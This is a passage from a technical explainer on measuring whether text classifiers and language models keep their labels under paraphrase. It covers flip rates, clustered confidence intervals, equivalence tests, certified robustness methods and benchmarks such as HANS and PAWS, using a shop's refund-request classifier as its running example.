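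On three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human ones. The human paraphrases differed more from the originals in vocabulary and sentence structure. Srikanth and colleagues conclude that testing with machine-written paraphrases alone can be misleading. The models that generated their paraphrases were no newer than GPT-3 and were not given the rest of the problem, so the gap may be smaller with current models.

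The human-written paraphrases were also looser than the shop should allow. The researchers required each one to keep the label and fit the situation but allowed small added details. For example, they accepted "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a paraphrase of "The man got a discount". Some of the inconsistency they attribute to phrasing may therefore come from changes in content.

Putting measured values of θ into the formula makes the consistency slightly too high, because the formula then compares each wording with itself as well as with the others. For the shop's six wordings per message, it gives 93.3% instead of 92%. If a classifier has three or more labels, the measure also counts two different wrong labels as consistent, so only the flip rate would reveal a change from one wrong label to another.

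### Confidence intervals when flips cluster

The shop tested only 400 messages, so its flip rate of 6.0% is an estimate. The textbook formula for a proportion treats the 2,000 pairs as independent and gives a standard error of √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 2,000) = 0.53 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 5.0% to 7.0%.

This interval is too narrow because the pairs aren't independent. All five pairs for one message share the same original, and if that original is close to the threshold, several of its paraphrases are likely to flip. The shop chose messages at random, so the message is the right unit of analysis. The flip share is 0.4 for each of the 60 affected messages and 0 for the rest. The average of these shares is still 6.0%, and their standard deviation is 0.143. The standard error is 0.143 ÷ √400 = 0.71 points, and the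 interval runs from 4.6% to 7.4%. The 2,000 pairs contain as much information as about 1,100 independent ones.

More clustering would widen the interval further. If the 120 flips had come from 24 messages in which all five paraphrases flipped, the flip rate would still be 6.0%, but the interval would run from 3.7% to 8.3%. Testing more messages usually narrows the interval more than adding paraphrases of the same ones.

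The tester can get a similar interval without a formula by resampling whole messages, a method known as a clustered bootstrap. The program draws 400 messages at random with replacement from the original 400, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time it draws a message, it includes all of that message's paraphrases. It then calculates the flip rate, repeats both steps 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of these rates. If many messages came from the same customer or followed the same template, the program should resample customers or templates instead.

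*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) measured whether AI assistants recommend the same brands when a buyer rephrases a question, such as from "best CRM" to "top CRM" (a CRM is software for managing customers). For rewordings of this kind, the average overlap between the two lists of brands was 0.288 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with about 6,000 paraphrase runs, the clustered interval ran from 0.215 to 0.361. Treating every run as independent would probably have given a far narrower interval.

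### Subtracting replay noise

That study also reran unchanged prompts about 6,000 times to measure how much the lists varied without any rewording. The shop needs the same comparison before it can attribute its 6.0% flip rate to wording. Suppose the tester replays each of the 400 originals five times and the label changes in 30 of the 2,000 comparisons. The replay noise is then 1.5%, which is 4.5 percentage points below the flip rate.

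The tester finds an interval for the excess by subtracting each message's flip share under replay from its flip share under paraphrase, then resampling whole messages as before. A message's paraphrases and replays have to stay together in the resampling because an original near the threshold tends to flip in both. If the 30 replay flips fall in 30 of the 60 messages that also flipped under paraphrase, one in each, the interval is about 3.4 to 5.6 points. It excludes zero, so replay noise alone is unlikely to explain the excess.

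The number of replays should match the number of paraphrases, especially for the any-flip rate. The label changed at least once in five replays for 30 messages (7.5%), and at least once in five paraphrases for 15% of messages. Comparing five paraphrases with a single replay would exaggerate the effect of wording, because the label would have more chances to change across the paraphrases.

Subtraction can also remove too much or too little. An original that scores 0.90 may keep its label in every replay, while its paraphrase scores 0.51 and often changes label. Those changes come partly from noise and partly from the new wording, which moved the score close to the threshold. If the tester replays the paraphrases too, they can compare the most common label for each wording, which removes most of the random changes.

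### What a comparison of accuracy misses

Comparing accuracy on the originals with accuracy on the paraphrases is simpler, but it can hide label changes because flips that correct an error offset flips that introduce one. Suppose the shop's classifier is right on 360 of the 400 originals, or 90%. Of the 120 flips, 70 turn a right answer into a wrong one and 50 do the reverse. That is a net loss of 20 right answers among the 2,000 pairs, so accuracy on the paraphrases is 89%. Accuracy falls by only one point, although rewording changed the label on at least one paraphrase for 15% of the messages.

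Statistical tests of accuracy also miss flips that cancel out. McNemar's test compares the number of changes in each direction, *b* and *c*, using the statistic (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*). For the shop, it is 20² ÷ 120 = 3.3, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If 150 flips had gone each way, the statistic would be zero. Allowing for clustering further weakens the evidence that accuracy changed, giving a 95% interval for the difference of −2.5 to +0.5 points.

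*Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) used McNemar's test to judge whether language models answered consistently when the wording changed. It applied the test to comparisons where accuracy had not already differed significantly, and found p-values above 0.1 in all of them. But the test detects only an imbalance between gains and losses in correct answers, so many answers could have changed without producing a significant result.

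The "Invariance under Equivalence" test is a more elaborate version of the same comparison. It has three steps.

1. Replace a random share of the training examples with paraphrases, and train a classifier on the result.
2. Compare the classifier's accuracy on the original test set with its accuracy on a paraphrased copy, using a paired test that matches each text with its own paraphrase.
3. Repeat the training and the comparison several times, with a stricter significance level to allow for the repeats. With five repeats, for example, a p-value has to be below 1% instead of 5%.

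The retraining addresses a common objection to paraphrase tests, that a classifier fails only because its training data contained no wording of that kind. If the classifier still loses accuracy after training on such paraphrases, this explanation is weaker. A failed test is therefore informative if the paraphrases are valid, but a pass is much less so. The paired test uses the average difference in correctness, so gains and losses cancel, and a small test set may miss a real drop. The test also evaluates a training method, whereas the shop wants to know about the classifier it already has.

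Reporting the two directions separately is more useful. In the shop's data, 70 of the 1,800 pairs with a correctly labelled original flip (3.9%), compared with 50 of the 200 pairs with a wrongly labelled original (25%). Thomas and Thomas build their main measure on this idea. They take only the theorems that a model gets right in the original wording, and count how many it gets wrong in at least one other wording. On the 43 theorems that all the models got right, the rate was 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.7% for DeepSeek V3. Accuracy on the original wordings can't explain this gap, since it was 100% for both. But DeepSeek's figure is based on only two theorems, so its true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

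### Setting a tolerance in advance

A real classifier is unlikely to have a flip rate of exactly zero, so the shop has to decide what rate is acceptable. It should do this before seeing the results, because a tester who already knows the rate is 6.0% can easily justify a limit of 8%.

The shop then has to show that the flip rate is below the tolerance. Failing to find a significant effect isn't enough, because a small test can miss a large effect. If the shop tested one paraphrase of each of 20 messages and saw no flips, the true flip rate could still be almost 14% by the bound for zero events.

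A suitable test compares the tolerance with a one-sided 95% upper bound, which lies 1.645 standard errors above the estimate. For the shop, this bound is 6.0 + 1.645 × 0.71 = 7.2%, so the classifier passes with a tolerance of 8% but fails with 7%. If the tester had wrongly treated the pairs as independent, the bound would have been 6.9% and the classifier would also have passed at 7%.

A quantity such as accuracy or an average score can rise or fall, so the tester needs a limit in each direction. An equivalence test uses two one-sided tests to rule out a rise or a fall larger than the margin. At the 5% level, it passes exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margins. The shop's change in accuracy has a 90% interval from −2.3 to +0.3 points, so it passes with a margin of 3 points. This shows that average accuracy changes by less than 3 points, but individual labels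 can still flip.

The same caution applies to *GENIE*, which used an equivalence test to compare novelty scores before and after paraphrasing. The test checked whether the average change in score was smaller than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the original scores, but large rises and falls for individual texts could cancel out in that average. The margin is also unrelated to any classification threshold. If many of the shop's messages scored between 0.49 and 0.51, a tiny change would flip their labels.

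An effect can be statistically detectable and still too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) gave language models the same logic puzzles in English and Korean. McNemar's test found a difference for four models, but none was larger than 4.8 percentage points, and all the models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. Because almost any difference becomes detectable with enough data, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which had more than 11,000 paired trials, reports the smallest margin at which its result would pass an equivalence test. For the shop, that margin is the upper bound of 7.2%, which readers can compare with their own tolerance.

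Someone still has to choose a tolerance, or margin, before using the classifier. It has to be smaller than the smallest effect that would matter, but published choices often have little justification. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) used a margin of 10 percentage points to compare success rates on 40 tasks, and acknowledges that its records contain no reason for this value based on costs or sample size. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) used a margin of 5 points, which was also the size of the effect its rival hypothesis predicted. The paper notes that passing the test was therefore compatible with that hypothesis.

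*The Deterministic Horizon* could not use a paired test because its 5,000 results per condition were not linked item by item, and it calls its finding of equivalence only suggestive. The shop can avoid this problem by recording which original message each paraphrase and replay came from.

The shop could base its tolerance on how much harm it does to treat customers differently because of how they write. But an overall tolerance can hide a complete failure on a rare class. Suppose only 12 of the 400 messages ask for a refund, all 12 use the word "refund", and none of their 60 paraphrases do. The keyword rule then flags all the originals and none of the paraphrases. If no other message contains the word, there are 60 flips among 2,000 pairs, a flip rate of 3.0% with an upper bound of 4.4%. The rule would pass with a tolerance of 5% even though it missed every reworded request. The shop therefore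 needs a separate tolerance for actual refund requests, and enough of them in the test to measure their flip rate.

### Correcting for invalid paraphrases

The calculations so far have assumed that all 2,000 paraphrases keep the correct label. Suppose that 60 of them (3%) don't. These pairs don't belong in the test, because a perfect classifier would change its label on every one. That leaves 1,940 valid pairs, but the number of valid flips depends on how many of the invalid pairs flipped. If all 60 did, they account for half of the 120 measured flips, and the true flip rate in this sample is 60 ÷ 1,940 = 3.1%. If none did, the rate is 120 ÷ 1,940 = 6.2%. Without more information, the tester can conclude only that the rate is between these limits.

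The limits widen quickly as paraphrases get worse. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), annotators checked automatic paraphrases and judged between 33% and 92% of them valid, depending on the kind of paraphrase and the model that wrote it. Some were rejected only because they were unrealistic, so they may still have had the correct label. But if only a third of the shop's paraphrases had kept the label, its 120 flips would be compatible with any rate from 0% to 18%.

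The most efficient way to narrow the limits is to have people label all 120 paraphrases that flipped. If 36 are invalid, 84 flips remain. Invalid paraphrases among the other 1,880 affect only the denominator. With 24 of them, the rate is 84 ÷ 1,940 = 4.3%, and even with 100 it would be 84 ÷ 1,864 = 4.5%. The labellers should receive the 120 mixed with other paraphrases, so that they can't tell which ones flipped.

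Invalid paraphrases can also distort comparisons between classifiers, because the better classifier may respond correctly to the changed meaning and be penalized for it. In an audit of MathCheck, a mathematics benchmark, Thomas and Thomas found invalid paraphrases in 4 of 129 groups. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

They found these paraphrases by looking for cases where at least three of four models got the original right and the paraphrase wrong. This takes little effort and needs no human labels at first, but agreement between models doesn't prove that a paraphrase is invalid. The models may all rely on the same words, the weakness a paraphrase test is supposed to reveal. The method is a good way to choose paraphrases for people to check, but it is too unreliable to justify deleting any without that check.

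### Counting replies that contain no label

A trained encoder always returns one of its labels, but a prompted language model can reply with text that the shop's software can't read as a label. Rewording can make this more common. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested five small language models at temperature zero on 150 prompts, each with five variants that kept its content. Many of the prompts asked for a bare label or a single choice, but the models often answered the variants in conversational prose. About 22% of the replies to these variants contained the correct label as a whole word. According to the paper, about 78% were entirely outside the set of permitted answers.

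These figures add up to 100% without a category for permitted but wrong labels, so some of the 78% may be ordinary errors. The figures also don't reliably show how often the shop's classifier would fail, because the researchers varied whole prompts. If a variant makes the request for a bare label less clear, a reply in prose is reasonable. The shop should reword only the customer's message, unless it wants to test its own instructions.

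In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) tested reworded instructions by having eight language models sort 4,000 news articles into four topics. They kept the articles the same but worded the instructions in four ways. The models had to reply in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. With the original instructions, 94.7% of Llama-3-8B's replies contained readable JSON, but with one of the rewordings only 14.8% did. When the researchers used a more lenient program that looked for a topic anywhere in the reply, agreement between wordings on Llama's topics was often above 90%. Most of the apparent failures were therefore in the format rather than the choice of topic.

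How the tester counts unreadable replies can considerably change the result. Suppose a prompted version of the shop's classifier gives a readable label for every original but not for 100 of the 2,000 paraphrases. Of the other 1,900 paraphrases, 120 flip the label.

| How the tester counts the 100 unreadable replies | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 120 ÷ 1,900 = 6.3% |
| Counts each as a flip | 220 ÷ 2,000 = 11.0% |
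| Treats each as "not a refund request", where 40 of the originals were flagged | 160 ÷ 2,000 = 8.0% |

Leaving out unreadable replies is the worst choice, because it removes the wordings that confuse the model most from the test. Such replies can be common. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* counted about 30% of one model family's responses as void because they had not followed the instructions. A better default is to treat "no label" as its own outcome and count a change to it as a flip. The tester should report the share of unreadable replies next to the flip rate, so that readers can tell changed decisions from formatting failures.

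If the deployed software treats an unreadable reply as "not a refund request", the last row of the table describes what customers would experience. But this rule can make a broken classifier look stable. A model that never produced a readable label would have a flip rate of zero, because the software would give every message the same label.

A program that accepts more varied replies will leave fewer unreadable, but it can misread some of them. If it searches for the word "refund", it will count "This customer is not asking for a refund" as a refund request. The tester should check a sample of replies by hand, including some that the program read without difficulty, and use the same program for originals, paraphrases and replays.

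## The worst rewording: search and mathematical guarantees

The shop's flip rate of 6.0% is an average over sampled paraphrases, so it doesn't rule out a rewording that fails every time. If a customer's refund depends on the label, the worst rewording may matter more than the typical one. A worst-case search tries many rewordings of a message to find one that flips the label. A mathematical guarantee, or certificate, proves that no rewording in a defined set can flip the label.

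If a search finds a valid paraphrase that gets a different label, and the difference repeats in replays, the classifier is sensitive to wording. A failed search doesn't rule out sensitivity, because an untried rewording might still change the label.

Some searches use the classifier's scores to find the rewordings that come closest to the threshold, then change those further. The share of messages that such a search flips is usually much higher than the flip rate. It doesn't estimate how often real customers would get a different label, because customers don't choose their words this way.

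### A search with five attempts

Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, ran a small search on six language-inference models, which classify whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. They used only sentence pairs that the tested model had labelled correctly. The language model Flan-T5-XL reworded the second sentence until it had produced five versions that the tested model classified as both implying the original and being implied by it. For example, "Sweat built up upon his face" became "The sweat had built up on his face". Two people examined 100 of these rewordings and judged 99% equivalent to the originals.

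At least one of the five versions flipped the label for 12.9% of pairs from MNLI, the collection the models were trained on, and for 23.7% of pairs from two other collections. These flips are hard to justify because the model had classified the two sentences as having the same meaning.

The highest rates, 41% to 49%, came from the three parts of ANLI, a difficult collection. The models labeled only 27% to 53% of its pairs correctly, and guessing among the three labels would get about 33% right. Many of their correct answers on the original pairs were therefore probably lucky guesses, which a small change could easily flip.

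Arakelyan and colleagues also report that about half of the flips on MNLI went to the opposite label, but this figure includes every flip away from "neither", which has no opposite. When the correct answer was "implies", 13.4% of pairs flipped, but only 2.8% flipped to "contradicts". The study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested no large language models.

### A proof for a three-word message

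Suppose a simple version of the shop's classifier adds up a weight for each word and flags any message that scores at least 1.0. A customer writes "Need refund urgently", and the tester allows one substitute for each word.

| Word | Weight | Allowed substitute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| need | 0.2 | want | 0.1 |
| refund | 1.5 | reimbursement | 0.4 |
| urgently | 0.3 | immediately | 0.1 |

The original scores 2.0, so the classifier flags it. Each of the three words can stay or change, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. The lowest score is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the tester can't guarantee that the label stays the same. The four versions with "refund" score 1.7 to 2.0 and the four with "reimbursement" score 0.6 to 0.9, so the label depends only on which of these two words is used. If "reimbursement" weighed 1.0, the lowest score would be 1.2 and the classifier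 would flag all eight versions.

Because the score is a sum, the tester can find the lowest-scoring version by taking the lower weight at each position. A message of 100 words with one substitute each has about 10³⁰ versions, too many to score individually, but the tester can prove which is lowest from only 200 weights.

### Interval bounds in a neural network

In a neural network, the effect of one word can depend on the others, so the tester can't reliably find the worst rewording by choosing the worst word at each position separately. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) adapted interval bound propagation, a method from image recognition, to this problem. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the method to text at about the same time, including changes to single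 characters.

1. For each number in a word's embedding, find the smallest and largest values among the word and its allowed substitutes.
2. For each calculation in the network, work out the smallest and largest results that those ranges allow.
3. Continue to the final score. If its whole range is on one side of the threshold, no permitted combination of substitutes can flip the label.

The final range can be wider than the range of scores that real words produce. Suppose the network represents a word as (1, 0) and its only substitute as (3, 2), and the score is the first number minus the second. Both words score 1. But the method tracks the two numbers separately, as ranges of 1 to 3 and 0 to 2, so it calculates a score range from 1 − 2 = −1 to 3 − 0 = 3. With a threshold of 0.5, it can't certify the label, even though both words receive the same one. A failed certificate therefore doesn't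 prove that a flip exists. In the three-word example, by contrast, the lowest score belonged to a real message.

Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by training networks to keep the worst-case error within the intervals low. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test texts that a classifier labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly in every permitted version. Their movie reviews had a median of 10³¹ permitted versions, so they couldn't test every version to find the true share. Certified accuracy gives a minimum for it, and accuracy after a search gives a maximum. The table shows both for a convolutional network, which combines information from short runs of neighbouring words.

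| Training method | Accuracy after search (maximum) | Certified accuracy (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Randomly substituted examples added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Training on the interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the last network, the true share is known to within one percentage point. For the one trained with random substitutions, it could be from 0.3% to 35.2%, because the search may have missed flips and the intervals may have been too wide. In one of the ordinary network's failures, replacing "found" with "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than" changed a negative label to positive.

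Training on the bounds lowered accuracy on unchanged reviews from 89% to 81%. But once the network was trained, certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the search took over three hours.

The method works best on shallow networks, because the intervals' excess width can grow from layer to layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found that the intervals for BERT were too wide to be useful.

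### Voting over random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses randomized smoothing, which needs only a classifier's outputs and therefore works on deep networks. The method makes many copies of a message, randomly replaces the words in each copy with related ones, classifies every copy and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the original classifier used alone.

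The proof depends on how much the lists of random replacements overlap. Suppose "refund" and "reimbursement" each have a list of 100 words, and 95 words are on both lists. If a customer writes "reimbursement" instead of "refund", 95% of the random draws can be matched with identical ones, so no label's share of the vote can change by more than 5 percentage points. For a message of *L* words, let *q*₁ be the smallest overlap between the first word's list and that of any permitted substitute, and so on. Even if every word changes, no label's share can move by more than

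*Q* = 1 − *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*_L.

The label is safe if the winner leads the runner-up by more than 2*Q*. This is the earlier condition that the margin must exceed 2 × TV, with TV replaced by *Q*, an upper limit on TV that the tester knows before anyone rewords the message.

With three words and overlaps of 0.95, *Q* is 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%, so the winner needs a lead of more than 28.5 points. A vote of 80% to 20% is safe, but one of 60% to 40% isn't. With 14 such words, *Q* is 51% and the required lead is more than 100 points, so even a unanimous vote isn't enough. Long texts can still qualify because many words have no permitted substitutes, so their overlap is 1 and they don't raise *Q*.

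Longer lists tend to overlap more, but they also include less suitable words. When Ye and colleagues raised the maximum length from 20 to 100 words, a convolutional network's certified accuracy on movie reviews rose from 65.6% to 81.2%, and its accuracy on unchanged reviews barely fell. At 1,000 words, accuracy on unchanged reviews dropped from 88.1% to 67.5%, which lowered certified accuracy to 65.1%.

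With BERT, certified accuracy reached 87.4%. A search had reduced an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy from 91% to 20.1% on the same task. On Amazon reviews, the method's certified accuracy was only 24.9%. These certificates have a small chance of being wrong, for example 1%, because the program estimates the vote from a sample of copies. Sampling also makes each classification much slower.

Certified accuracies are hard to compare between papers. Ye and colleagues measured 79.7% for Jia and colleagues' method on movie reviews, while the original paper reported 74.2%. The two papers chose synonyms by different rules, so their figures cover different sets of rewordings.

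### Attempts to certify language models

Because smoothing doesn't require access to a model's internals, it can also work with a hosted language model. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied it to ChatGPT-3.5, using 1,000 altered copies of each text. On average, they certified the label against changes to 1.58 words in movie-review sentences and 3.51 words in news articles, which is often fewer than a normal paraphrase changes.

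Even these numbers may be too high. The method first cuts each text down to its most informative words, and the certificate covers changes to this shortened text. The method then removes some words at random and fills the gaps. The proof assumes that the new words depend only on the words that remain, but the method appears to choose synonyms of the words it removed.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, instead classify copies of the text with randomly deleted words and take a vote. Their guarantee covers a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, so the reworded text can be longer or shorter than the original. They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by a factor of up to 10³⁰. Only about five extra edits could account for that increase, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 200-word text has about 10 million versions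 that differ in one word.

Both of these guarantees allow any word to replace any other, including words that change the correct label. One substitution turns "I want a refund" into "I want no refund". A certificate that covers a single substitution guarantees that both messages get the same label, so one of the labels is wrong. For a short message like this, a larger certified number of substitutions can indicate a worse classifier.

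Some papers also use the word "certified" for the result of a search. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for a convolutional network that sorts questions by topic. The paper defines this as the accuracy after a search on 1,000 texts that the network had already labelled correctly. The network was right on 63.3% of unchanged texts, so it was still right on only about 57% of all texts after the search. The paper also derives a mathematical limit on how far the outputs can move, but its main results don't give the share of texts for which that limit guarantees the label.

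### Limits of a guarantee

A certificate covers only the rewordings the tester has defined. If the tester's list of rewordings has no substitute for "refund", the keyword rule gets a perfect certificate on every message that contains the word. The guarantee doesn't cover "I want my money back for the kettle", because swapping single words can't turn "a refund" into "my money back". *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) notes that adding more rewordings can only weaken a guarantee, so a short list makes a classifier look better.

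The list can also contain bad synonyms. Jia and colleagues considered making a classifier treat all neighbouring words as the same word, which would guarantee that substitutions had no effect. But when they linked each word to its neighbours, then to its neighbours' neighbours and so on, 19,122 of their 50,000 words ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore allowed only direct neighbours of the original word and used a language model to reject substitutes that made the text much less probable. A bad synonym that remains on the list can prevent a good classifier from being certified, just as an invalid paraphrase can raise its flip rate.

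Some methods avoid word lists by certifying a region around a sentence's embedding. Such a region can contain many points that don't correspond to any sentence and can still miss real paraphrases. *NLP Verification* (2024) calls this problem the embedding gap and proposes measuring how well certified regions extend to newly generated rewordings.

A proof may also assume exact arithmetic, while the shop's server rounds its numbers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how this complicates judging verification tools. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that produces it, and the organizers run that input with fixed software. Even so, they acknowledge that results extremely close to a boundary can depend on numerical details. If the lowest possible score barely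 clears the threshold, the shop should check that the gap is larger than the server's rounding errors.

For a small set of rewordings, the shop can get a guarantee without any of these methods by running the classifier on every one. If it writes 50 paraphrases of a standard refund request, including "I want my money back", and the classifier flags them all, the label is certain for those 50 texts under the tested conditions. The guarantee can cover free paraphrases that a synonym list would miss, but it doesn't extend to any text outside the set.

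## Finding out which features of the text the classifier uses

A paraphrase can flip a label for several reasons. It may have removed a word the classifier relied on. If the original scored 0.51 against a threshold of 0.5, changing almost any word could have pushed it below the threshold. The paraphrase may also be in a style the classifier rarely saw in training. For example, "Kindly effect reimbursement forthwith" lacks the word "refund" and is also an odd way to write, and either feature could cause the flip.

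A pass is just as ambiguous, because the paraphrases may have kept the cue the classifier uses. Suppose the shop's training examples of refund requests came from a web form that puts an "Order number:" line at the top, and its other examples came from email. The classifier could learn to flag any message with that line. If the tester rewords only the customer's sentences, the line stays and the label won't change, no matter how many paraphrases the tester tries. A message's length, topic words and paragraph breaks can also survive paraphrasing.

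To settle the matter, the tester has to find out which cues the data contains and then test whether the classifier uses them.

### Cues in the data

A bag-of-words baseline is a classifier that uses only which words or short phrases a text contains. The tester trains it on the same data as the real classifier and compares the two on the same test messages. If the baseline gets 93% right and the real classifier 94%, there is almost no evidence from this test that the real classifier does more than count words. The similar scores don't prove that it only counts words, since two classifiers can reach the same labels in different ways.

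In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) applied this check to 400 prompts that researchers use to evaluate probes for "evaluation awareness", a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. The test prompts were multiple-choice questions, and the rest were real users' requests. A bag-of-words classifier separated the two kinds with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 after Noël shuffled the labels. Words such as "choice" indicated a test, and words such as "write" and "message" indicated ordinary use. A probe could therefore score well on these prompts just by recognizing multiple-choice questions.

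A partial-input baseline is a classifier given only part of each input, chosen so that the correct label should be impossible to work out. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) built one for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers had created the data by reading a sentence and writing three more: one that must be true given the first, one that might be true and one that must be false. The researchers trained a simple word-based classifier on the workers' sentences without the originals. It labelled 67.0% correctly in the SNLI collection, where always choosing the most common label would give 34.3%. In another collection, MNLI, the figures were 53.9% and 35.4%.

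The cues came from the workers' habits. To contradict a sentence, they often used words like "nobody" or described someone as sleeping. To write a sentence that might be true, they often added a reason or purpose, which made it longer. Other collections have similar problems. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found in 2018 that in six of ten collections, a model that wasn't given the first sentence did better than always guessing the most common label.

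Gururangan and colleagues found such words by comparing how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. The measure is called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [*p*(word, label) ÷ (*p*(word) × *p*(label))].

Suppose 3,000 of the shop's 10,000 training messages ask for a refund. The word "refund" appears in 2,000 messages, of which 1,800 are refund requests. If the word and the label were unrelated, 30% of those 2,000 messages, or 600, would be requests. The ratio of actual to expected requests is 1,800 ÷ 600 = 3, so the PMI is log 3. A word that appeared only once, in a refund request, would have a higher ratio of 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts to keep rare words from topping the list.

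These methods find cues in the data, but they don't show that a given classifier uses them. As a first check, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into those their baseline got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three stronger models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap supports this conclusion, although examples with obvious cues may also be easier for other reasons. Guessing would score about 33% on the hard examples, so the model must also have used information that the baseline missed.

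The shop could train a partial-input baseline on its messages with the customers' own sentences deleted, leaving only the form's lines, greetings and signatures. If this baseline is more accurate than always guessing the most common label, the remaining text contains cues to the label. A baseline that does no better than chance doesn't rule out every cue, because some cues need the whole input. For example, a model given only the second of two sentences can't use the number of words the two share.

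### Adding and removing a suspected cue

To test whether the classifier uses the "Order number:" line, the tester can add it to emails that don't ask for a refund. To control for the extra length and changed layout, the tester adds a neutral line, such as "Sent from my phone", to another copy of each email. If the classifier flags 40 of 200 emails with the order line and 2 of 200 with the neutral one, the order line raises the flag rate by 19 percentage points compared with the neutral line.

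The tester can also remove the order line from real refund requests. If the labels don't change, that is weak evidence that the classifier ignores the line, because removal only tests whether the line is necessary for the label. Suppose the classifier flags any message that contains either the order line or the word "refund". A form message that contains the order line and says "I'd like a refund" would still be flagged if the tester removed either cue. Adding either cue to an unrelated email would reveal the reliance, because each is enough on its own to get the email flagged.

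Inserting words is harder than changing layout because a new word can change the correct label. For example, "You sent my last refund quickly, but where is my parcel?" contains the word "refund" but is still a delivery question. Someone has to check that each edit like this keeps the correct label, as with a paraphrase.

An inserted phrase can also sound unnatural. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, describe an earlier test by Naik and colleagues that added "and true is true" to the second sentence of each pair. The addition reduces the share of words the two sentences have in common without changing the correct label. But if a classifier then makes more mistakes, the cause could be either the lower overlap or the strange phrase.

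### Keeping the words and changing the label

The two texts in a contrast pair share the suspected cue but have different correct labels. The keyword rule flags both "I want a refund" and "I don't want a refund", so it gets one wrong.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen used this principle to build HANS, the test set on which 100 copies of BERT later gave such different results. They suspected that classifiers predict that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. In MNLI's training data, this shortcut gave the right answer for 2,158 examples and the wrong answer for only 261, an accuracy of 89%. They wrote 30 sentence templates, half where the shortcut works and half where it fails, and generated 1,000 examples from each.

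All four models tested, including BERT, were almost always right when the shortcut worked. When it failed, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. This difference is better evidence of a shortcut than low accuracy alone, because examples that were just difficult would probably cause errors in both cases. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, but they scored 75% when the correct answer was "follows" and 77% when it was "doesn't follow".

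*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) did the same for models that judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but describe different trips. A widely used collection of Quora questions had only about 1,000 pairs with identical words, and 80% of those were paraphrases, so a model trained on it got few examples in which word order changed the meaning. Zhang and colleagues made new pairs by swapping words and by back-translation, and had five people judge each pair.

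| Model | Quora pairs | PAWS pairs | PAWS pairs, after training on similar ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

About 31% of these PAWS pairs were true paraphrases, so a model that always answered "same meaning" would score almost as well as BERT did at first. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS to 85.0%, with no loss on ordinary Quora pairs. BERT could therefore learn to use word order, but it hadn't learned to from its original training data. Its lead of only 7 points over the bag-of-words model on the Quora test understated how much more it could learn.

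Adding such examples to the training data can also create new shortcuts. Most of McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's models did very well on HANS after training on similar examples. But in one experiment, the researchers left out the passive sentences whose correct answer was "follows", and BERT got none of that type right. The training data still contained passive sentences with the opposite answer, so BERT may have learned that nothing follows from a passive sentence. The tester should include some kinds of contrast pair that were not in the training data.

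HANS and PAWS each test one suspected weakness. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend routinely adding contrast sets to test collections. To make one, experts choose examples from the test data and make small edits that usually change the correct answer. They don't look at a model's answers while editing, so the set isn't tailored to one model's mistakes. For most of the ten collections in the paper, each edit took one to three minutes.

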